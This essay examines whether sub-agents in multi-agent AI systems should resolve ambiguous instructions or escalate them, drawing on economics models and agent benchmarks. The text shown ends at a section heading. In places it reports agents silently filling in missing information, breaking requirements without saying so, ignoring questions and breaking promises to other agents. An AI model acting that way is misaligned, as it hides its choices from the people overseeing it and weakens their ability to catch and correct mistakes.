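# Who should resolve ambiguity in a multi-agent AI system: lower tiers deciding for themselves or escalating

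## What it means for a lower tier to settle an ambiguity itself

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a database or an email account. Developers now often split one job among several agents. A person instructs one agent, which divides the work and hands the parts to others. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a helper agent works in its own context window, and the developer can limit which tools it may use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that whoever delegates a task also assigns some authority and some responsibility for the outcome.

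The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the whole system acts. *Tiers* are the levels in the chain of instruction, with the principal at the top. A *coordinator* is an agent in the middle that divides work among others and combines or reviews their results, and a *sub-agent* receives its task from another agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" more broadly for anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to, so a coordinator counts as a principal for its sub-agents. The narrower sense matters more for deciding who should resolve an ambiguity, because only the party at the top can say what it wanted.

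An *ambiguity* is a gap, vagueness or contradiction in an instruction that leaves several courses of action open. An agent that meets one can settle the question itself or *escalate* it, which means asking a higher tier and waiting for the answer before acting on that question. The agent's *discretion* is the range of questions it may settle without asking. Almost nobody proposes that agents escalate every ambiguity. OpenAI (2025) calls explicit confirmation of every step impractical in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and warns that constant trivial requests could teach users to approve everything. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) says agents are expected to fill in details on their own while controlling side effects.

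### One instruction and its gaps

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells a coordinator to "clean up inactive customer accounts before the audit". The coordinator assigns one sub-agent to select the accounts, another to remove them, and a third to notify the customers.

"Inactive" may mean no login for a year or no purchase for a year. A customer with a standing order buys every month without logging in, while another browses every week and never buys. "Clean up" may mean archive, which the shop can undo, or delete, which it cannot. The request could therefore mean at least four different jobs, and the manager may not have thought about which she wanted.

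Gaps come in several kinds. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and had human annotators remove or obscure pieces of information that an agent would need. They sorted the resulting 1,131 gaps into three kinds:

- Missing information (42% of the gaps) is a required value that the instruction leaves out. One of their database questions concerns "quick pit stops" and gives no duration that would count as quick. In the shop, the manager has not set how much notice customers should get before their accounts go.
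- Ambiguous information (36%) admits several valid readings. A request for "countries in the Middle East" covers different countries for different users, much as "inactive" covers different customers.
- Contradictory information (22%) cannot all hold at once. One question asks for statistics on northern California schools and then names southern ones. The shop would face this if a note in its database told staff to keep every account until the auditors had finished.

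The percentages describe how the annotators composed the benchmark, so they are no guide to how often each kind turns up in ordinary work.

Whether an instruction has a real gap also depends on what else the agent can see. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes linguistic ambiguity, where an expression has several meanings, from underspecification, where the words and the available context together fail to establish what the user wants. The word "inactive" has two possible meanings, but if the shop has a written policy that defines it, the instruction is incomplete only for an agent that has not read the policy.

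Many gaps become apparent only once the work has begun. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with a tool for asking questions but no means of inspecting the database. It raised 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could inspect the database. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often in the text of the request. In a tiered system, the sub-agent querying the customer table may therefore be the first to find that logins and purchases diverge, after the manager and the coordinator have both moved on.

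### Execution, interpretation and permission

Interpreting an instruction means choosing what it means, which comes before executing it. If the removal sub-agent deletes an account that is not on its list of accounts to delete, it has made an error of execution, and anyone who holds the list can find it. If it deletes every account on the list because it took "clean up" to mean delete, it may carry out each step flawlessly and still produce the wrong outcome. Comparing the work with the instruction will not expose this error, since the instruction fits both readings.

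OpenAI made much the same distinction in 2025. In its examples, an assistant misunderstands the task when it is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, but makes an execution error when it understands a question and gives the wrong medication dosage. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec and published a reorganised edition in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists a new taxonomy of risks among the changes but finds the document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

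She and her colleagues distinguish three faults in a single tool call. An agent can pick the wrong tool, as when a user asks it to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him $30. It can pick the right tool but give it wrong or ungrounded values. Or it can commit to one of several possible readings without asking. For example, a user tells it to "handle" a request and it pays overdue tickets, though the user might have wanted to reject them or merely hear about them. The first two are mostly faults of execution and the third is one of interpretation, but the categories can overlap. If a sub-agent enters "14 days" as the notice period when nobody gave one, it has supplied an ungrounded value under their scheme, and it has also decided something on the manager's behalf.

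Permission to act is separate from authority to interpret. Permission covers what an agent's tools and credentials let it do. Tomašev and colleagues want it to shrink at each step down the chain, so that a sub-agent receives only the access its own part requires, such as read-only access to certain rows of a database. These limits contain the damage a sub-agent can do, but they don't indicate what the principal meant. The removal sub-agent must be able to delete accounts to do its job, but that ability does not settle whether it should delete these particular accounts. The selection sub-agent can only read the database and so looks harmless, yet if it decides that "inactive" means no purchase, it has chosen which customers lose their accounts.

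A good mandate would therefore cover both permissions and discretion. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI asks for an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope sets the agent's permissions by listing allowed tools, a spending limit and a time limit. It also defines the agent's discretion by listing the sub-goals it may pursue and the points at which it must pause for clarification. An agent that delegates must hold its sub-agents to the same scope.

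### What a sub-agent can do on meeting a gap

Take the removal sub-agent, with a list of accounts and the words "clean up". It has at least seven courses open to it.

| Response | What the removal sub-agent does |
|---|---|
| Escalate to the coordinator | Asks the agent that gave it the task whether to archive or delete, and waits |
| Escalate to the principal | Gets the question to the manager, directly or through the coordinator, and waits |
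| Look for the answer in its surroundings | Searches the shop's policies and the records of earlier clean-ups |
| Act on a flagged assumption | Deletes, and reports that it took "clean up" to mean delete |
| Act on a silent assumption | Deletes, and reports only that it has finished |
| Take the reversible reading | Archives, since the shop can still delete later |
| Stop | Leaves the accounts alone and ends its part of the job |

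A lower tier that settles an ambiguity itself usually starts by looking for more information. Trinh and colleagues define the skill they test, "selective escalation", as recognising that neither exploration nor inference will close a gap and that someone with more context must. The lower tier also has to weigh what it finds. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text that reaches a model through a tool or a document has no authority unless someone higher up has given it some. A current retention policy is strong evidence of what the manager wants, but a record showing that a colleague deleted accounts three years ago is rather weak evidence.

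A lower tier can act the same way whether it flags an assumption or makes it silently, but flagging tells the tier above what was assumed and gives it a better chance of catching an error. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the new edition of OpenAI's manual. A model helping someone compare job offers may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and open to correction.

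Current models differ in whether they tell the user how they settled an ambiguity. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller variants, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. When a user's requirements conflicted, the first group generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while the second more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. These were single agents dealing with a user, so the results do not show how the same models behave when another agent gives the orders.

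A lower tier can choose the reversible reading only when one of the readings can be undone. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant should propose archiving them instead and check that the user agrees. This approach helps the removal sub-agent but not the notification sub-agent, which cannot unsend a message telling a customer that her account is closing. The reversible reading can also be wrong. If the manager wanted the data gone before the auditors arrived, archiving it is a mistake, although she can still correct it.

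Stopping resembles escalation, except that the agent doesn't ask anyone a question. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the response to a failure should depend on how reversible the task is. When a failure is irreversible and the stakes are high, they call for immediate termination or escalation to a human. Stopping has a drawback too, because the audit will go ahead with the accounts untouched.

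An agent can combine several of these. Archiving the accounts, saying so, and asking whether to delete them later joins three of the seven.

### When the coordinator answers

Escalating to the coordinator can be mistaken for asking the principal. Suppose the removal sub-agent asks whether to archive or delete, and the coordinator replies "delete". The coordinator may see more than the sub-agent does, since it has the manager's original wording, and it can impose one reading on all three sub-agents. But on this question it has only the same two words, "clean up", so unless it consults the manager or finds her answer somewhere, it has guessed. A lower tier has then still settled the ambiguity at its own discretion. The coordinator had the same options as the sub-agent, except that the next tier above it is the principal.

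A sub-agent has little way of telling when an instruction rests on the coordinator's guess. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude coordinator acts as an operator or user for its Claude sub-agents, the two roles in which a customer normally instructs the model, so its guess reaches them as an instruction. Whatever the sub-agents send back counts only as information, so if one of them flags an assumption, the coordinator may pass it on to the manager or leave it out of its summary.

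Often the coordinator has interpreted the instruction before any sub-agent could ask. The practitioner rickhigh notes in *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents* that a sub-agent starts with a fresh context and learns about the job largely from the message its parent writes. If that message reads "delete the accounts on this list", the removal sub-agent sees no ambiguity to resolve. The coordinator's messages to different sub-agents may also conflict. The selection sub-agent could be selecting accounts by logins while the notification sub-agent writes to customers about their lack of purchases.

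Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberation. They warn that when this zone is wide, agents in a long chain of delegation can pass on a small mismatch of intent without examining it. They want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough that they should challenge the delegator or ask for a human check.

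### Three positions

Some argue that lower tiers should resolve ambiguities themselves, because the agent that encounters an ambiguity usually has the relevant details and every question sent upward takes time and attention.

Others argue that lower tiers should escalate ambiguity, because only the principal knows what the principal meant, and a lower tier's wrong guess can spread through other agents' work before anyone sees it.

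The third position is limited discretion, under which an agent settles some questions and escalates the rest. Its advocates want the agent to escalate whenever its probability of being right falls below a threshold that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The positions differ on four points. The first is whether agents recognise the questions they should not settle, for example, whether the removal sub-agent would notice that "clean up" has two meanings. The second is whether an agent permitted to archive accounts will only archive them. The third is which tier decides best, and the fourth is whether the manager can still catch the agents' mistakes after they have acted.

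## The case for letting lower tiers decide

On this view, an agent that finds a gap in its instructions should normally look for the answer, choose the most sensible reading and carry on. Its defenders can accept that the principal knows best what she wants, because their case rests on the facts she lacks and the burden of asking her. Most of the arguments come from economists who studied firms and markets. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, points out that theories of this kind largely predate modern AI, so each needs checking against what language-model agents are like.

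### Facts that do not travel up well

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the central planner of an economy must somehow leave decisions that depend on local knowledge to the "man on the spot". He allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" stays scattered among individuals. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows about openings that will be gone in a week. This knowledge gets lost on its way to a centre because anyone who compiles statistics has to lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision.

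Suppose the selection sub-agent in the online shop reports that 4,000 customers have not logged in for a year. That figure includes both people who left long ago and customers who still receive a standing order every month. A coordinator could make a bad decision from this accurate number, and it would not know what to ask, because the report doesn't mention standing orders.

Reports also lose detail at each tier. *Sequential subagents*, a set of slides for a UT Austin programming course, gives an example in which the first summary of an agent's findings drops the source links, qualifiers and open questions, and a summary of that summary keeps only the conclusion. The example is for teaching and wasn't measured, but losing open questions would matter a great deal here, since an unresolved ambiguity is an open question.

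Hayek's argument fits AI agents imperfectly, partly because a sub-agent's evidence is mostly text, which it can copy upward whole. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an account of the system behind Claude's Research feature, recommends that sub-agents save some kinds of results as files and pass up a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone". But a coordinator that reads everything its sub-agents read loses much of the benefit of dividing the work. The limit is therefore how much the coordinator can read, which may not matter for a narrow question. A sub-agent that asks "Do customers with standing orders count as inactive?" gives the coordinator the relevant local fact in one sentence.

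The other reason is that a sub-agent works for the manager's ends, while Hayek's individuals use what they know "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A sub-agent can discover that some customers buy without logging in, but it can't learn from the database whether the manager wants to keep them. Often the answer is obvious, since few shops want to delete paying customers' records. When it isn't, the agent can use its local knowledge to notice the question but not to answer it.

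Hayek also accepted that the man on the spot needs wider information to coordinate his decisions with everyone else's. In a market, prices provide that information. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know that it has become more expensive, but not why. Sub-agents have no such prices, so the coordinator has to include the wider information in their instructions.

### What a question costs

Escalation takes time, and it holds up more work when agents run in parallel. Suppose a coordinator waits for ten sub-agents to finish, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of stopping to ask a question. The chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Questions that are rare for any single agent would then delay most jobs, and if the manager who has to answer is in a meeting, nine finished pieces of work may wait for the tenth.

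In Anthropic's system, a lead agent started a set of sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, so one slow search could block the whole system. A sub-agent waiting for an answer would block it in the same way. This could lose much of the time saved by working in parallel. Anthropic reports that running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Designers can reduce the delay by letting agents run asynchronously, so that the others continue while one waits. Anthropic expected this to be worthwhile, but warned that it makes results harder to coordinate and errors harder to contain. An agent can also ask its question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

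Escalation also uses the manager's attention. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the principal's time and attention an "unpriced scarce corporate resource". Because attention has no price, a firm that looks only at monetary returns will keep too many decisions at the top. They suggest that headquarters should demand a higher return from the activities it runs itself than from those it delegates. By the same reasoning, a lower tier should escalate a question only when the answer is worth more than whatever else the manager could have done with that attention.

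"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority over too many matters has no time to study each one. She does best to approve what her subordinate proposes, because she might otherwise pick something worse, so the subordinate holds the real authority. Similarly, a manager who answers forty questions by accepting forty suggestions keeps formal authority but has little real authority, and the agents have to wait for each answer.

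This argument is much stronger against asking the manager than against asking the coordinator, because computing time usually costs less than a person's time. But if the coordinator can only guess what the manager meant, the lower tier gets only a guess in reply.

### Does authority encourage initiative?

Aghion and Tirole's best-known argument for delegation is that people with authority try harder. In their model, a subordinate looks into several projects and recommends one. The harder he works, the more likely he is to learn what each would yield, but he bears the burden of that work himself. The principal can investigate too, and if she learns the facts, she picks her own favourite project whatever he recommends.

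Suppose the principal holds formal authority and learns the facts half the time. When she is informed, she chooses her own favourite project and the subordinate gains nothing from his research, so his return on becoming informed is half the value of getting his favourite. If he held formal authority instead, he would get his favourite whenever he was informed, even if she was informed too. If her favourite is worth 40% as much to him as his own, his return rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the value of his favourite. He therefore investigates more, but the principal has to accept his choice.

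Investigating thoroughly takes up an employee's own time, but a language-model agent gives up nothing comparable, and whoever runs it pays for the computing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent that finds investigation no burden investigates fully whether it or the principal has the authority, provided there is some chance that the principal will not already know the answer. Delegation then reduces the principal's control without making the agent investigate any more.

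Anthropic's report on its early agents supports the same conclusion. The agents usually did too much. They started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and kept going when they already had enough results. Anthropic responded by adding rules about effort to the prompts. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research may get more than ten sub-agents. These instructions changed how much effort the agents spent without changing which agents had authority over others.

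This is one company's account of one product, and training could leave a model with something that works like an aversion to effort, such as a habit of finishing early. But the initiative argument applies only if an agent investigates less because it expects a superior to overrule it, and Anthropic describes nothing like that. I would not base the case for lower-tier discretion on this argument.

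Another of Aghion and Tirole's ideas, "contingent delegation", carries over better. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal may step in afterwards. She does so only when she would lose more by leaving the action alone than by reversing it. This saves her attention whether or not the agent cares about authority. In the shop, it would suit archiving but not deletion.

### Why an agent's decision can beat its advice

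Delegation can also help when the agent already knows the facts and needs no encouragement. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a principal may do better to let such an agent decide than to ask for its advice, even if their goals differ slightly. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that the distortion in the agent's advice is "an order of magnitude larger" than in its decisions.

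The standard version represents the decision as a single number. For the shop's clean-up, the number runs from 0, where the shop removes no dormant accounts, to 1, where it removes all of them. The right value, which economists call the *state*, depends on what is in the database, and only the sub-agent has looked. To the manager, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the right value, so missing by twice as much is four times as bad. The sub-agent wants the right value plus a fixed amount b, the *bias*, and both sides know b. With b = 0.1, a sub-agent that finds the right value to be 0.4 would prefer 0.5.

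*The agent decides.* It overshoots by b every time, so the manager loses b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.010.

*The manager decides without any information.* She picks the middle, 0.5. Her average squared miss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

When the agent reports and the manager decides, the manager cannot trust precise reports. If she did, a sub-agent that found 0.4 but wanted her to choose 0.5 would report 0.5. She would expect this and discount the report, so the sub-agent would exaggerate more. *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2024), analyzes this situation, in which the agent can send any message without penalty and the manager cannot check it. The agent can credibly say only which of several intervals contains the state, and the manager then picks the midpoint of that interval.

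At the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, which requires each interval to be 4b wider than the one before. At b = 0.1, the widths differ by 0.4, so two intervals that fill the range must be 0.3 and 0.7 wide. The agent reports "low" for states up to 0.3, and the manager chooses 0.15. Above 0.3, it reports "high" and she chooses 0.65. At a state of exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. A third interval would not fit, because widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8 add up to more than 1.

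Within an interval of width w, the manager's average squared miss is w²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability w. Adding up the two intervals gives (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is three times what delegation costs her. For N intervals, the general formula is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss if all N intervals were equal, which arises because even an unbiased report, if vague, leaves the manager guessing within an interval. The second term is the extra loss that arises because the bias makes the intervals unequal.

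With two intervals, the second term is b², so the loss from advice is 1/48 larger than the loss from delegation. With more intervals, the second term alone exceeds b². In this version of the model, delegation therefore beats advice whenever the advice contains any information. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible and the agent's advice is worthless. Delegation still beats deciding without any information from the agent until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29.

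| Bias (b) | Intervals the agent can use | Loss if the agent advises | Loss if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation has its largest relative advantage over taking the agent's advice when the agent is nearly unbiased. Cutting the bias from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the loss from letting the agent decide by a factor of 100, but the loss from acting on its advice by a factor of only about nine.

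Sharing some authority can also improve the advice the principal still needs. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that giving an agent control over one activity can make its reports on a complementary activity more informative, and that this gain can outweigh the principal's loss of control. When the two activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

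An AI agent has no career to advance, so it is less clear where its bias would come from. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, traces one possible source to the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. Park compared a Llama model before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a business decision changed, and it ranked the interests of stakeholders differently. A company that uses such a model can adjust its prompts but cannot undo the training.

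If the sub-agent and the coordinator run on the same model, they may well share a bias. The sub-agent would then have no reason to slant its report to the coordinator, and the coordinator would not be inclined to correct the bias. In Dessein's argument, the gap that matters is between the agents and the manager.

### When the agent reports honestly

All of this depends on the agent shading its report. If it finds 0.4 and reports 0.4, the manager chooses 0.4 and loses nothing, while delegating would still give her a loss of b². Dessein's reason for delegating therefore doesn't apply to an honest agent, and the manager should keep the decision unless the loss from asking exceeds b², which is 0.010 on the same scale when b = 0.1.

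An agent with no bias would also report truthfully, since, as Wolitzky notes, common interests make full disclosure possible. Asking for its advice and delegating to it would then lead to equally good decisions, so if asking took any time or attention, it would be better to let the agent decide. Someone who defends lower-tier discretion because AI agents want what their principals want therefore has to rely on the argument about time and attention, since Dessein's model doesn't support their case.

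People distort their reports less than the simplest theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof gave a worker information that a manager lacked. The manager could either let the worker choose among three projects or hear the worker's message and then choose. In three of four possible states, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project gave her 120 points and the worker 10, while the worker's best project gave the worker 120 and the manager 10. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when they conflicted. Managers often kept the decision. The experiment shows that a biased informant can still be worth asking, though human subjects playing for payoffs are a weak guide to language models.

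The honesty of AI agents depends partly on their design, because developers can train models to report what they find. In everyday-task tests by Song and colleagues, some models filled in missing information without saying so, which suggests that not all developers have achieved this. However, Dessein's argument depends on lower tiers slanting their reports to get their way, which is a different failure from leaving out an assumption.

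Dessein's basic model assumes that the principal knows nothing the agent doesn't, and this assumption also fits ambiguity badly. A manager who has given an ambiguous instruction often knows something the agent doesn't, which is what she meant. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that advice can beat delegation when the principal has private knowledge.

Now suppose the right decision is the sum of a fact that only the sub-agent sees and a preference that only the manager knows, and let v be the average squared error in the sub-agent's guess at that preference. If the sub-agent decides, the manager's loss is now b² + v. If it only advises, her loss at b = 0.1 is still 0.031, because she can add her own preference to its report. At that value of b, delegation is better only while v is below about 0.021, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore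 supports letting the sub-agent resolve ambiguity about the facts, but gives much weaker support when the ambiguity is about what the manager wanted.

### How Anthropic briefs its sub-agents

Anthropic gives the sub-agents in its research system considerable freedom. Each one searches on its own, judges what it finds and chooses its next query. Anthropic's reason, which resembles Hayek's, is that nobody can fully plan research in advance, because each discovery changes what is worth looking for. Anthropic's prompts mostly give agents good heuristics, along with explicit guardrails to keep them under control. The lead agent could not steer the sub-agents while they ran, so a sub-agent that met a gap had little choice but to settle it or finish with the question open.

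On Anthropic's internal evaluation, the system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Both models have since been superseded. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The agents divided the companies among themselves and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. But the evaluation compared many agents with one, so it did not test whether sub-agents do better by deciding for themselves or by asking. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the amount of computing, since multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as an ordinary chat.

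Anthropic at first let its lead agent send sub-agents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each interpreted the instruction in a defensible way, but together they divided the work badly. Anthropic now has the lead agent give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task.

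The UT Austin slides present these four parts as a contract. In their example, an agent must find out why a course schedule PDF is out of date. It returns the cause, the evidence and one minimal fix, and may read files only in certain folders. It must not redesign the system that builds the PDF, and it stops after finding one testable cause or after twelve minutes.

A brief like this settles many questions of interpretation before the sub-agent starts and leaves it to choose the method. In the shop, the objective would define "inactive" by either logins or purchases, and the sub-agent would choose which tables to search and in what order. Anthropic's account therefore supports letting sub-agents decide how to do a task more than it supports letting them decide what the task is. When its sub-agents misread vague instructions, Anthropic had the lead agent write fuller ones.

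Granting discretion is also less risky in research. A sub-agent that searches for the wrong thing wastes computing and may weaken the final answer, but it doesn't delete anyone's account. Anthropic cautions that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to tasks where the agents' work has many dependencies. The shop's clean-up is such a task, because the letters to customers must match the selection.

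## The case for sending ambiguity upward

Those who want lower tiers to escalate point to dependencies like the one between the shop's letters and its selection of accounts. They can grant that the lower-tier agent often has better facts, but they object that it sees only its own part of the job, while an ambiguity can affect the whole job. They also argue that some gaps concern things only the principal can know.

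### Sensible choices that clash

Suppose "inactive" has two readings, and each sub-agent independently picks the one the manager intended with probability 0.8. Two sub-agents will both be right 64% of the time (0.8²), both be wrong 4% of the time (0.2²), and disagree the remaining 32% of the time. Five sub-agents will all pick the intended reading only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

If the coordinator instead chooses once and tells every agent, their work doesn't conflict. The chance of a fully correct job rises from 33% to 80%, even if the coordinator has no more information than the other agents about what the manager meant.

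The calculation assumes that the sub-agents guess independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they had the same training and tend to interpret a word the same way. We can allow for this by assuming that all five sub-agents make one shared choice with probability r and otherwise choose independently.

| Chance of a shared choice (r) | All five right | Some disagree | All five wrong |
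|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

When copies always agree, they do exactly as well as the coordinator, so its ruling adds nothing. But they are all wrong in a fifth of jobs, and a shared mistake is harder to spot because no two pieces of work conflict. A coordinator that only guesses can't reduce that 20%, so someone has to ask the manager or find her answer.

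The argument also depends on the parts of the work having to match. If five sub-agents each clean up a separate fifth of the customer list, misreadings will affect one-fifth of the list on average, whichever tier decides. But if the coordinator decides, a misreading affects the whole list, so a shop that could survive a few wrong deletions but not thousands might prefer to let the sub-agents guess separately.

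### Experiments with divided work

Programming offers a fairly clean test because two pieces of code either work together or fail. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different functions of the same Python class, a bundle of functions that share stored data. Neither agent saw the code that sets up this data, so each had to infer the data's format from the written description. The combined code passed 58% of its tests when the agents had full descriptions and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent that wrote the whole class and could see the set-up code passed 89% with full descriptions and 56% with only names and inputs.

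The experiment's design widens the gap. Chacón Sartori told one agent to always store data as lists and the other to always use dictionaries, so the conflict was built in. The single agent also had information that the pair lacked. Chacón Sartori attributes about 16 percentage points of the gap to difficulty coordinating and 11 to the missing information. I read the experiment as evidence of how much damage conflicting choices do, since it can't show how often agents would make them unprompted.

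In a follow-up experiment, Chacón Sartori asked a third agent to merge the work of two agents that had seen only names and inputs. When the third agent had the full description, the merged code passed 89% of tests, the same share as the single agent's. Adding a report of the conflicts between the two agents' code didn't improve the result. A coordinator therefore gains little from knowing that its sub-agents disagree if it doesn't know which of them is right. It can prevent a conflict by deciding the matter in advance, but it needs the missing information to repair one.

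Agents may struggle to settle such questions among themselves. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents separate features to add to the same program and let them message each other at any time. The features usually required changes to overlapping code, but all 652 tasks were feasible, because the researchers had written a joint solution for each set of features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that implemented both features. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent messages too late to matter and broke promises about what they would change.

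Newer models have overtaken those used in both experiments, and neither experiment let the working agents ask a coordinator. The experiments measure how much worse the results are when agents decide separately, which is the most that escalation could improve them.

### Cognition's argument and its revision

The best-known practical statement of this worry is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Yan argues that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. In Yan's example, a coordinator has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one sub-agent for a background and another for a bird. The first produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine them.

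Yan thinks agents should share their full histories, not just the original request, since the request usually comes out of a longer conversation and the coordinator may have looked things up before dividing the task. Even then, the bird and the background may come out in different styles because neither sub-agent can see what the other is drawing. Yan advised using a single agent that makes every decision in sequence.

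This problem is harder than the one in the 0.8 calculation. A sub-agent that draws a bird in one style has probably not noticed that there was a question to send upward. Escalation helps with ambiguities that agents recognise, but in most of Yan's examples nobody recognised that there was a choice to make.

Ten months later Cognition revised its view. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some systems now work in practice, mainly those in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Yan says the original objection still holds for swarms of agents that write in parallel. Cognition has also moved towards tiers, with a manager Devin that can now split a large task among child Devins and coordinate them.

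Getting this to work took more effort than Cognition expected. Managers gave over-detailed orders about code they did not know well, and agents assumed that their children had the same knowledge they did. By default, children did not send their manager messages meant for other agents, which Yan attributes to training that never required it. Yan also says it is unsolved how a child should raise a discovery that ought to change its siblings' work. The sub-agent reading the shop's customer table would face this problem if it found that logins and purchases diverge. The case for escalation therefore currently relies on a channel that developers have to build deliberately.

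Cognition also tried an arrangement in which a cheaper model could consult a stronger one when it got stuck. Passing on the cheaper model's whole history worked better than passing on a selection, and a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better than a narrow one. If the stronger model had not seen a relevant file, it tended to make up theories when it should have told the cheaper model to read the file and ask again. A coordinator that receives a single question without context from a sub-agent might well make up theories too.

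Yan is not very worried about copies of one model sharing mistakes. Cognition's review agent, which starts without the coding agent's history, finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. These are the company's own figures for its own product. Code also gives a reviewer something to check, since a logic error is visible in the code whatever the reviewer believed beforehand. But if two copies both take "inactive" to mean no login, nothing in the customer table will show them if they are wrong.

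### Meaning that drifts down the chain

Agents restate the task at every handover between tiers. In ordinary software a message is either right or wrong, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that messages between language-model agents can drift in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. For example, a shop's instruction to "clean up inactive customer accounts before the audit" might become "remove accounts with no login for a year", and then "delete these 4,000 records". Each version is a fair rendering of the one before, but the last no longer mentions the audit, which may have been a reason to keep the records. If each handover preserves the intended meaning nine times in ten, three handovers preserve it about 73% of the time.

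The "zone of indifference" is the range of orders that agents follow without deliberation, and it helps explain why no agent in the chain objects. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions set the boundary of this zone in current AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. "Delete these 4,000 records" violates neither, so each agent behaves like "an unthinking router".

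Tomašev and colleagues take a second explanation from aviation, where a steep "authority gradient" between a captain and a junior officer can stop the junior from speaking up. The captain may also overestimate what the junior knows and so give an under-specified order. They suggest that an AI agent could be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because models tend to flatter and to follow instructions.

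Their remedy, "dynamic cognitive friction", is an agent's readiness to challenge a request that is permitted but unclear. This differs from a safety refusal because the removal sub-agent would not object to deleting records in general, but would ask whether these particular records should be kept until the auditors have finished. It could ask this only if it knew about the audit, so friction at the bottom of a chain depends on how much context the tiers above pass down.

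Drift can also affect the question. If two coordinators paraphrase a sub-agent's question on its way to the manager, she may receive a different question, and her answer has to pass back through the same coordinators. The drift argument therefore supports sending the manager's exact words down and the sub-agent's exact question up more than it supports asking whichever agent is one tier higher.

### What only the principal can supply

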